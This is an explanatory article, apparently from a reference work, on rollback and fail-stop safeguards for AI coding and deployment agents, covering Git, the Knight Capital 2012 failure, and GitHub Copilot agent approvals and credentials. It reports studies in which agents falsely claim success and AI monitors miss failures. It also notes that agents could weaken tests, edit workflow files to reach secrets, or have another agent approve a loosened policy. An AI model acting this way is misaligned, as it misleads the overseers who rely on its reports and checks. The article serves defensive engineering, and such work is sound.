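# Rollback and fail-stop design for AI coding and deployment agents

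## How code reaches production, and what it means to stop or undo a change

Rollback and fail-stop design limit the damage when a change to running software goes wrong. A rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its code, configuration or data. A fail-stop design makes a component halt detectably when it fails, instead of continuing to act wrongly. Engineers developed both ideas long before anyone let a language model run commands, and now apply them to deployment agents, which are AI systems that can change, release or operate software by running commands or calling interfaces themselves.

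"Production" is the system that real users depend on, including its real data. Many teams also keep a staging environment, a separate copy of the system where they can try a change before it reaches users. How much harm an agent's mistake does depends a good deal on whether it happens in production or staging.

### From an edit to live users

Suppose an online shop lets customers type their phone numbers in any format, and the owners ask an agent to store every number in one format. The agent writes a dozen lines of code that reformat a customer's number at each login, and adds a setting that turns the reformatting on. But the reformatting mistakenly strips the country code from foreign numbers.

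At first the mistake exists only in the agent's working copy of the files, where the relevant safeguard is a limit on which commands the agent may run. The agent then records the change as a commit in Git, the program most teams use to keep their code's history. Each commit has an identifier, so anyone can later look up exactly what changed, and it can carry a signature that shows which key was used to sign it. The agent needs a credential to send the commit to the team's shared repository. A narrow credential, such as a deploy key, limits a machine to a single repository.

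The commit goes onto a branch, a parallel line of the code's history, and the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main line. A server then runs automated tests, and a colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. A test gate is a rule that blocks a change until specified tests pass. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* describes how a team can block pull requests that fail their checks or lack a set number of approvals.

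According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check satisfies the rule if its status is successful, skipped or neutral, so a skipped check does not block a change. Under certain settings, GitHub also dismisses an approval if the code that the branch started from changes after the reviewer approves it.

In the shop, the tests contain only domestic numbers. They pass, the reviewer approves, and someone merges the branch. A build step turns the source code into a package that servers can run. Deployment then puts the package on the production servers along with its configuration, the settings the team keeps outside the code. On Heroku, a hosting platform, a single command builds and deploys the code, creating a numbered release. The release's log entry records the commit's identifier, who deployed it and when. Changing a setting there also creates a release but needs no commit,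 so rules about pull requests do not apply.

From here on, the safeguards rely on monitoring the new version as it runs. A team may first send it a small share of traffic (a canary release). Monitoring software tracks errors and response times, and an urgent alert can page the engineer on call. These safeguards may miss the shop's bug, because the site stays fast and returns no errors while the bug shortens phone numbers.

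An application's data sits in a database, a store of records that the application reads and writes as it runs. The database is separate from the code repository. A backup is a copy of the data that the team keeps so that it can restore anything it loses. To reach a database or a hosting platform, a program usually presents an access token, a secret string that works like a password. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Tests and reviews check only changes that go through the repository, so an agent with a broad token can bypass them by changing production directly.

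### What fail-stop means

The term comes from research on hardware faults. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building dependable systems out of processors that halt automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. In a follow-up of 1984, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, spelled the definition out as three properties:

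- **Halt on failure.** The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- **Failure status.** Any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted.
- **Stable storage.** Part of its storage survives the failure unharmed, and every other processor can read it.

Halting keeps the error from spreading. Detection lets another processor take over the work, and stable storage preserves the state that processor needs to continue. Schneider conceded that real processors have none of these three properties, so he designed an approximation.

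To withstand one failure, Schneider's design has two processors run the same program while three storage processes, each on a different processor, hold copies of the stable storage. Whenever the program writes to stable storage, both running copies must send the same request. If the requests differ, or only one arrives, the storage processes send both running copies a "halt" message and set a variable called *failed* to true. Other processors can read that variable, and once it is true no further write takes effect. To withstand *k* failures, the design needs *k* + 1 running copies and 2*k* + 1 storage copies, because a majority of the storage copies must still be correct after *k* break. Beyond *k* failures it guarantees nothing, and Schneider noted that no finite amount of hardware could remove that limit.

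Much of Schneider's model carries over to deployment agents. In the model, the order to halt comes from outside the faulty processor, and the check happens when the processor writes, because a fault can reach other processors only through what the faulty one writes. For an agent, the comparable moments are when it merges code, deploys it or runs a command that alters a database.

Comparing outputs is a poor way to detect an agent's errors because the method relies on copies that run an identical program and fail independently. Two runs of one language model may produce different code that is equally correct, or they may make the same mistake and produce the same wrong answer. Ordinary software can also repeat an error across copies. In the shop's bug, every server strips the country code in the same way, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the problem. An agent's work needs to be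 checked against something other than another run's output, such as a test, the actual state of the system, or what a person meant to ask for.

### Why an agent does not halt unaided

An agent that has gone wrong usually keeps working. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, from seven models and three scaffolds (the software that passes output to the model and executes its commands). In the median failed run, which was 27 steps long, the agent made its decisive error at step 7. By about step 12 the typical run was past recovery, meaning the annotators saw no successful correction afterwards, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Once past that point, 18% of the runs ended quickly. The other 82% went on, many of them fixing the wrong problem or repeating an approach that had already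 failed.

In one example, an agent running GPT-5 issued a command to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent carried on as though it had worked and wrote an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, 21 steps after the mistake, when the agent tried to record its work in Git.

By Schneider's definition, this agent lacks the halt on failure. It does not reliably have the failure status property either, because an agent's own report is a poor signal of failure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, mostly at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents in simulated customer service also claimed to have completed actions that had not happened. Such claims made up 13% of failures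 for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with six other models in between.

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025, so today's rates may be lower, but the problem persists. The test cases in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) come from runs of two newer models, gemini-3.7-flash and gpt-5.6-luna. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs done, and in 393 of the 1,074, the environment held a wrong value that the agent's log recorded as successfully set.

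A second AI system could monitor the agent, but in two studies models had limited success at detecting failures. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs in progress and flag those already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of such runs, and it flagged fewer than one in ten failures while recovery was still possible. Advani asked five models to separate false claims of success from real ones by reading the transcripts. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

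Checking the system's actual state looks more promising than rereading the transcript. In the one domain of Advani's data where a simulated customer could check the state independently, false claims of success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% and 48% in the other two. This is a single domain with 15 such cases, and Advani declined to draw a causal conclusion from it.

A forced halt probably belongs where Schneider put it, at the point where a mistake is about to reach something shared. Halting an agent at its first error would be cruder, and it would stop many runs that would otherwise succeed, since 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had recovered from at least one error.

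### Four things that "rollback" can mean

"Rolling back" a bad change in production can mean at least four operations, and each fixes little of what the others fix.

| Operation | What returns to an earlier state | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting a commit | The code in the repository | The running servers, until the next deployment; configuration; data |
| Redeploying an earlier build | The program on the servers | The repository; data |
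| Restoring configuration | The settings | The repository; the program; data |
| Restoring data | The contents of the database | The repository; the program; the settings |

Products combine these in different ways. Heroku's rollback command copies the earlier build and settings into a new release, so it covers two rows of the table. It does not change the Git repository or anything stored in a database. Heroku describes the result as a temporary fix and recommends reverting the commit and deploying again if the code is buggy. Otherwise, the bug would still be in the repository and the next deployment would bring it back.

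Even this simple command has limits. It restores the old settings for attached services but doesn't change the services themselves, so a restored setting can refer to a database that no longer exists. Old releases also expire, because Heroku deletes a release's stored build once the release is both more than 30 days old and outside the 20 most recent.

Now suppose the shop's bug was live for one afternoon, and 900 customers with foreign numbers logged in. An engineer reverts the commit, redeploys the morning's build and switches the setting off. All three operations succeed, and the next customer to log in keeps her country code. Monitoring looks as healthy as it did before, but the 900 stored numbers are still missing their country codes. The old code displays them as they are, and nothing in a shortened number shows whether it was French or Brazilian. Rolling forward, which means repairing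 the fault with a new change, has the same problem because new code cannot compute a country code that wasn't saved. Unless the team guesses the codes from delivery addresses, it needs a copy of the data from before the release.

Getting that copy is a separate job. On Heroku, a database rollback creates a new database with the data as it was at a chosen time, and somebody still has to copy the 900 numbers from it into the shop's live database. According to Heroku's *Can I rollback my essential tier Postgres database?*, rollback is available only from the standard tier up, and customers below that can return only to a backup that already exists. The team also has to stop the faulty build before restoring the numbers, or the next logins will damage them again.

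People may also use "rollback" to mean returning an agent's own memory or conversation to an earlier point. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge whether this kind of rollback would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. None of the runs altered a production system, so 35 is, if anything, an overestimate for agents that do.

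Removing an error from an agent's history can make its later work worse. Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after they had saved a wrong value, edited the history, and let another model continue the task. When the edited history showed the correct value as already set, the second model got 44% of the next target items right, against 50% with the history left alone. When the history kept the error and added a note giving the correct value and stating that the wrong one was still in place, it got 66% right, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The two edits differed in more than accuracy (the note came in a user's message, for example), so the experiment does not settle why one helped and the other hurt. For the shop, the results suggest a simple precaution: the engineer who hands the work back to an agent after the rollback should tell it that 900 phone numbers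 are still wrong.

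## The Knight Capital failure of 2012 and the rollback that made it worse

On the morning of August 1, 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US stock brokerage, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Engineers tried to fix the fault with a rollback, but the rollback spread it. The software used no AI, but the failure began with a routine deployment, a task that teams now give to agents.

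The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), covers the morning of the failure and the years of small decisions that led to it.

### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, was a router that took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill it.

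In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on August 1. To mark orders for the program, Knight reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" had once switched on a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but whose code was still on the servers. The new release was supposed to delete that code, so that "yes" would switch on the new program instead.

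Power Peg had also broken since anyone last used it. It originally used a counter of the parent order's traded shares to stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on after that, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. Installing in stages can work like a canary release, but it probably could not have revealed this mistake. The program had not started, so presumably no live orders had the flag set, and only those would have shown that the eighth server behaved differently.

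### The morning of August 1

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed customer orders for the new program that were marked for pre-market trading. An internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30.

The deployment mistake that would soon cause the losses also triggered the emails, which named a feature nobody had used for nine years. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A page would have gone to one engineer with a duty to respond, although a team still has to decide which errors should trigger a page. The SEC concluded that including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure.

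When the market opened, seven servers handled the program's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on the orders it received and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's order system recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. From 212 small customer orders, Knight got over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, about 19,000 per customer order. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement order uses that figure for executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

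Soon after the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account collected trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Those trades could come from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell what was causing the buildup. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

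The SEC found that this rollback "worsened the problem", but did not report when it happened or how many orders reached the seven servers afterwards. We therefore can't tell from its findings how much of the loss the rollback caused.

### Why the old code was no longer safe

The old code had run for years without this fault, so returning to it may have looked like the cautious choice. It had been safe because orders did not arrive with the flag set to "yes". By the morning of August 1 they did, and uninstalling the new code from SMARS did not change the orders Knight's other systems were sending it. The engineers restored the flag's old meaning on the servers while incoming orders still used the new one.

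A rollback is safe only if the older version can handle the inputs the system receives now. A version's good record shows only that it could handle the inputs it received at the time. Other programs may since have started sending new fields or using an old field in a new way, and they will keep doing so after one component is rolled back. The old code may also mishandle data that the newer version has already stored.

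Knight could have made its rollback safe before the release. If Knight had used a new flag, the old code would probably not have recognized it, and might have rejected the orders or handled them normally. Knight could also have deleted Power Peg in a separate release some weeks earlier, so that rolling back one version would have restored code without it. Rehearsing the rollback by sending a few flagged orders to the old version in a test environment should also have revealed the endless child orders.

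Once the trouble had started, Knight's safest first step would have been to disconnect SMARS from the market. Clearing the flag on new orders would have protected the seven good servers, but Power Peg might have kept trading against the orders it already had. Knight could then have rolled forward by copying the new code to the eighth server, since that code was working correctly on the other seven.

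The SEC did not record why the engineers uninstalled the new code. Suspecting the newest change is sensible, and the release did cause the fault, because one of the eight servers had not received the new code. Removing the code from the other seven spread the fault to all eight. A deployment agent instructed to roll back whenever errors rise after a release could easily make the same mistake. To avoid it, the agent would first need to compare what is running on each server and check what the older version does with current traffic.

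### What a hard limit would have done

Knight's staff tried to find the cause of the problem before stopping it. An automatic limit can halt a system without anyone knowing what is wrong.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the internal account where the unwanted trades piled up, but no software stopped new orders when the account passed that limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. At an even pace, those positions would have grown by roughly $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit almost at once.

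Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts, so a person had to watch it. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display each account's limit, so the viewer had to know it. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they broke their profit-and-loss limits.

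A limit on total exposure would have been crude but effective. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If software had blocked all further orders once exposure reached, say, $100 million, the same rate would give a loss of about $7 million. The loss might well have been lower, because a smaller position would have moved prices less.

A check on the router's output could have acted sooner. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the shares already traded plus those in open child orders should never exceed 500. The SEC listed this kind of comparison, between orders entering and leaving SMARS, among the controls Knight lacked.

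Both checks have to come after the component that might fail. Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, but most of them came before SMARS, where only 212 ordinary customer orders would have reached them. SMARS itself limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 did. Schneider's fail-stop design also puts the halt at the point where a faulty processor's output would reach something shared. A comparable limit for a deployment agent might cap how many records it can delete or how many servers it can change in an hour, and the software enforcing the cap would have to be outside the agent's control.

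### What the market access rule requires

US law already required brokers to have such limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with all of it by the end of November 2011. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that introduced the rule, gives an example close to what later happened at Knight. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

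The text of the rule, § 240.15c3–5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue. They need controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- Reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates.

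The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

One commenter on the proposed rule asked the SEC to measure exposure by completed trades. The SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly for that, and required brokers to count orders as they enter them. It did let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to trade, since some strategies complete only a small share of their orders. The SEC also let brokers split a customer's limit across venues. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer on five exchanges can set $200,000 on each, but it can't raise the limit on one exchange because the customer hasn't used all of the limit on another. Otherwise the customer's total exposure could exceed $1 million without breaching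 the limit on any exchange.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that a system does not satisfy the rule if it lets a bad order through and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. The same objection applies to a monitor that lets an agent's command run and then tries to reverse it.

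Knight believed that it complied with the SEC's market access rule. Its staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, even though an earlier accident had given them reason to. In October 2011, one trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that desk's system. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

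A limit also has to be set at a useful level, and someone has to control who can raise it. The SEC staff's answers allow a broker to raise a threshold after the threshold has blocked orders, as long as the broker documents its reasons. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, reports that some firms had thresholds that were missing or unreasonable for their business, and that some did not make sure temporary increases were reversed. It recommends regularly testing that hard blocks trigger.

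### Trades that nobody could take back

Halting SMARS stopped new orders, but Knight still held the positions it had accumulated. Exchanges can cancel some erroneous trades under rules fixed in advance. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but, according to the financial news outlet The Trade, cancelled trades in only six. The law firm CMS (2012) reported that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, defended the use of clearly defined rules. She also said that the exchanges' circuit breakers, which had paused trading in individual stocks with large price swings, helped limit the damage.

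The remaining trades stood, because each had another party on the other side. Knight could only compensate for them by selling the shares it had bought and buying back the shares it had sold without owning, which was expensive. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's own trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Heavy buying tends to push a price up and heavy selling to push it down, so Knight's own orders had probably worsened the prices it traded at. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, a press report reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list.

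On August 2, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Its quarterly results, reported in Finextra's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, put the cost at $461.1 million including related expenses, which matches the SEC's figure. To survive, Knight took $400 million from a group of investors. Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reported that the investors received stock convertible into 73% of the company in return.

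## Approvals, signed commits and deploy keys in GitHub's Copilot agent

Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check its technician's work. GitHub builds a human check into Copilot cloud agent, an AI system that takes a coding task, works on it in its own cloud environment and proposes the result as a pull request. (Some GitHub announcements use its earlier name, Copilot coding agent.) The agent can write code without supervision, but it cannot merge it into a team's main branch.

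### Where the agent can write

When someone gives the agent a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, and the agent can push (send commits) only to that branch. If someone mentions @copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch. Previously, the agent opened a separate pull request on top of the existing one, and users can still request this, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026).

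GitHub says in its documentation of the agent's risks that the agent cannot directly run `git push` or any other Git command and can make only simple pushes. This presumably prevents it from overwriting a branch's history.

The branch protection rules a team sets for a branch, usually the main one, also apply to the agent. Besides approvals and passing checks, these rules can require signed commits or a pull request for every change. They can also stop people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. A team can let administrators or chosen programs bypass the rules, which can weaken all of these protections.

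Under these limits, the faulty phone-number code in the shop example would stay on a `copilot/` branch until a person merged it. Before then, the team could undo the agent's work by closing the pull request and deleting the branch.

Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions in text the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. GitHub also filters out text that is hidden on the page, such as HTML comments, and restricts the agent's internet access to reduce the risk of leaks.

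Before the agent finishes, it scans its code for security flaws using CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, and searches for passwords and keys left in the code. It also checks any new outside packages against a database of malware and serious vulnerabilities. Teams can switch these checks off. None of them covers missing country codes, but Copilot code review, a separate AI reviewer, also reviews the code and might notice them.

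### Why the tests wait for a person

Many teams run their tests through GitHub Actions, which runs scripts called workflows in response to repository events such as a push. By default, no workflow runs on the agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

A test run needs guarding because it executes code that the agent has just written, in a place that may hold the team's secrets. Suppose the shop's test workflow has a token for the production database. A test that starts by deleting all customer records, which is harmless on an empty test database, could then delete the real ones. The agent might also edit a workflow file, which would change what runs and which credentials it uses. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds those files.

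In March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators the option to skip this approval. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, waiting for a person delays test results and some teams want to iterate faster, but workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. By default, GitHub still requires approval, treating Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project.

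Skipping the approval seems reasonable if the workflows can only read the repository and have no secrets. Moving the deployment token into a different workflow file would not protect it, because the agent could edit that file on its own branch. It is safer to store the token in a GitHub "environment" that only the main branch can use. If the tests need secrets, reviewing the code after the workflows have run is too late to protect them.

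### Who can approve the agent's pull request

The agent opens its pull request as a draft and cannot mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A person has to take those steps, but GitHub cannot ensure that they read the code first.

If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who assigned the task to Copilot. GitHub already stops people from approving their own pull requests, but the agent's pull requests list Copilot as the author. Without the extra rule, one engineer could assign a task, approve the result and merge it alone. That engineer may also miss the same thing in review that they missed when writing the request. For example, a shop owner who forgot about foreign customers when assigning the task would probably forget about them again when reviewing the result.

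Somebody other than the assigner must approve the pull request, though GitHub's pages describe this restriction differently. According to its risk documentation, GitHub prevents the assigner from approving, while under its older review instructions the assigner can approve but the approval doesn't count. GitHub applies the same restriction to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. It attributes their pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them.

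The restriction matters only in repositories that require approvals. In other repositories, the person who assigned the task can review the result and merge it without a colleague. GitHub describes the restriction as covering only the person who asked for the pull request, so a colleague could ask the agent for further changes in a comment and then approve them. Teams may want a third person to approve in that case.

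### When the reviewer is also an AI system

In September 2026 GitHub began allowing Copilot code review to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the approval counts towards the required number if administrators have enabled the feature, which is off by default. Each Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards that number. Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, and GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if anyone pushes new commits.

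In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot code reviews to pull requests from bots, including the cloud agent, for organizations that enable the relevant policy. GitHub did not specify in its announcement about approvals whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it does, one engineer could assign a task and merge the result with an AI system as the only other reviewer. To prevent that, a team can require two approvals or let Copilot approve only low-risk files such as documentation.

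How much an AI approval is worth depends on what the reviewer misses. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates for three levels of Copilot review:

| Level | Share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

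Even Max missed about a third of the issues. Human reviewers miss bugs too, and these figures don't show how the two compare.

Lite has four AI reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it, so it can drop a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. Schneider's fail-stop design, by contrast, halts the program if its copies disagree even once. Voting is sensible for comments, since developers may stop reading a reviewer that raises many false alarms. It is riskier for approvals, because one serious unresolved finding should probably be enough to withhold approval. Instead of voting, Balanced and Max have another AI reviewer check the findings, and that reviewer can read files outside the proposed change.

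Using models from different companies to review code helps somewhat. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. Together the two models caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup.

Agent Merge, another Copilot feature, gets changes ready to merge but does not review them. It entered public preview in the code editor VS Code in early September, when GitHub (2026) said it resolves review feedback. GitHub also says Copilot can watch a pull request and fix blockers such as failing workflows and merge conflicts (clashes between edits on two branches). Clearing a blocker doesn't count as an approval, so the required approvals still have to come from people or from Copilot code review. Each fix that Agent Merge pushes also cancels any approval Copilot has already given. Reviewers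 should check how it fixed a failing test, since it could have weakened the test instead of fixing the code.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with Anthropic's Claude Ship, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement. This requires a suitable approval policy and GitHub's auto-merge, a setting that merges a pull request once it meets the branch's rules. One part of Ship fixes problems and explains how to roll back each fix, but cannot approve or merge changes. A separate part approves changes according to a plain-language policy, which the team stores as a file in the repository. It would be wise to have a person review every change to that file, because an agent could otherwise propose a looser policy and have another agent approve it.

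The Tech Portal also gives Anthropic's own figures for its Claude Code team. Between June and September, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share of changes it reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody has independently checked these figures. The lower share of reverts is encouraging, but it could also come from better models, easier changes or faults the team had not yet found.

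### What a signature on a commit covers

An approval records that someone accepted a change. A signature helps show where a commit came from. To see what it covers, it helps to know what Git stores. A commit is a short text record that contains:

- the hash of the "tree", which identifies the full set of files at that moment
- the hash of the parent commit, or of each parent if the commit merges two branches
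- the author's name and email address, with a time
- the committer's name and email address, with a time (the committer is whoever created this version of the commit, and may not be the author)
- the message

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. Git computes the tree's hash from the hashes of the files and folders in it, so the short record depends on every byte of the code.

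Signing then takes three steps:

1. Git assembles the record without a signature.
2. A signing program hashes the record and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. Git adds the signature to the record and hashes the whole thing. The result is the commit's identifier.

To check the signature, a program removes it from the record and tests it against the remaining text with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the code, the author's name or the message.

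Engineers usually keep their private signing key on their own machines and upload the public key to GitHub. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key. It probably does something similar for Copilot cloud agent, which cannot run Git commands. Keeping the key away from the agent is useful because an agent that could read it could sign commits outside GitHub's controls.

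GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key associated with an account and the committer's email address belongs to that account. It labels a signed commit "Unverified" if it can't verify the signature. An unsigned commit normally has no label.

Until April 2026 Copilot's commits were unsigned. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* explains that this blocked the agent from repositories that required signatures. A June 2025 blog post, *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, describes a developer who could not find a way to exempt Copilot alone, and so disabled the signature requirement before accepting the agent's pull request. That also removed the protection from commits that people wrote.

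The same developer showed why unsigned commits are a concern by copying Copilot's author details from the repository's history onto a new commit, which GitHub displayed as Copilot's work. The missing "Verified" label was the clue that it was fake. Git lets anyone enter any name in the author field, but a valid signature requires the private key.

The signature proves which key signed the commit and that nobody has changed the commit since. It doesn't prove that the code is right, and the commit with the shop's phone-number bug could have had a valid signature. It also doesn't prove that anyone authorized the task. If an attacker hid an instruction in a file and the agent followed it, GitHub would still mark the resulting commit "Verified".

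Merging can also remove the agent's signature from the main branch. GitHub offers three ways to merge a pull request:

- **Merge commit.** GitHub keeps the original commits with their signatures and adds a new commit that joins the branches.
- **Squash.** GitHub combines the branch's commits into one new commit and signs it with GitHub's key. The new commit is "Verified", but the signature no longer shows that the agent wrote the code.
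- **Rebase.** GitHub recreates each commit on top of the latest main branch. Each one has a new parent, so the old signature no longer matches and GitHub leaves the new commit unsigned. An engineer who rebases on their own machine can sign the new commits, but with their own key.

### Finding and reverting one agent's changes

Suppose the shop's team discovers in June that the agent misunderstood phone numbers in an April session. By then the main branch has hundreds of newer commits from people and other agent sessions. The team needs to find everything the agent did in that session.

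Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as a co-author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit message also includes a line that begins with "Agent-Logs-Url" and links to the log of the agent's session. The team could then proceed as follows:

1. Open the faulty commit and copy the link to its session log.
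2. Search the history for that link with `git log --grep`, which lists every commit whose message contains a given text.
3. Check that each result is "Verified", since anyone can paste the link into a message.
4. Read the log to see how the misunderstanding arose, and check whether other sessions shared it.
5. Run `git revert` on the commits, starting with the newest.

A revert adds a commit that reverses the changes in an old one, and leaves the old one in the history. Git may report a conflict if someone has since edited the same lines. Even without a conflict, a revert may break newer code that depends on what it removed, so the team should test the result before deploying it.

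The search works well only if the links reach the main branch. A squash merge writes a new commit message, which some teams set to contain only the pull request's title. Those teams can search for the pull request instead, since its page still lists the original commits. GitHub's search for pull requests by a person's name now also finds those the agent opened on that person's behalf.

The log helps explain a change, but it isn't reliable evidence of the result, as the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues studied showed. The team should therefore also read the code changes and check the stored phone numbers directly.

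### What each credential would let an agent do

GitHub controls and tightly limits how Copilot cloud agent can push code. Teams that run other agents on their own servers must give those agents credentials, and three types are common.

A **deploy key** is a pair of SSH keys. The team attaches the public key to one repository and puts the private key on the machine that needs access. The deploy key is read-only unless the team gives it write access.

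An **app token** comes from a GitHub App, a program that an organization installs on repositories it chooses. The app uses its own private key to request a token, which works for one hour. The app can limit each token to certain repositories and permissions, such as reading code or opening pull requests.

**Federated cloud credentials** let a workflow use a cloud account without storing a password for it. They rely on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity. GitHub gives the workflow a signed statement that names the repository and branch it is running on. The workflow sends this statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the details with conditions the team has set. If they match, the provider issues temporary credentials for a role, a named set of permissions in the cloud account.

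| | Deploy key | App token | Cloud credentials through OIDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Code in one repository, read-only or read and write | Chosen repositories and permissions | Whatever the role permits in the cloud account |
| Expiry | None | One hour | Set by the team, often one hour |
| Owner | The repository, so it survives the departure of whoever added it | The app | The cloud account, whose administrators control the role |
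| Revocation | Delete the public key from the repository | Revoke the token, or suspend the app to block new ones | Change the conditions to block new credentials, and separately block those already issued |

Suppose the shop has an old loyalty-points service that nobody uses, and the owners ask an agent to remove it. The agent misreads a configuration file and mistakes the checkout for it.

With a writable deploy key for the shop's repository, the agent can delete the checkout code and push the result. If branch protection requires a pull request, the push to the main branch fails. The agent can still push to another branch, but it can't open a pull request, because a deploy key works only for Git operations. Without branch protection, the push to the main branch succeeds, and if the shop automatically deploys every new commit there, customers can no longer pay. The key also doesn't expire,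 so it will keep working even though people may forget which machine has it.

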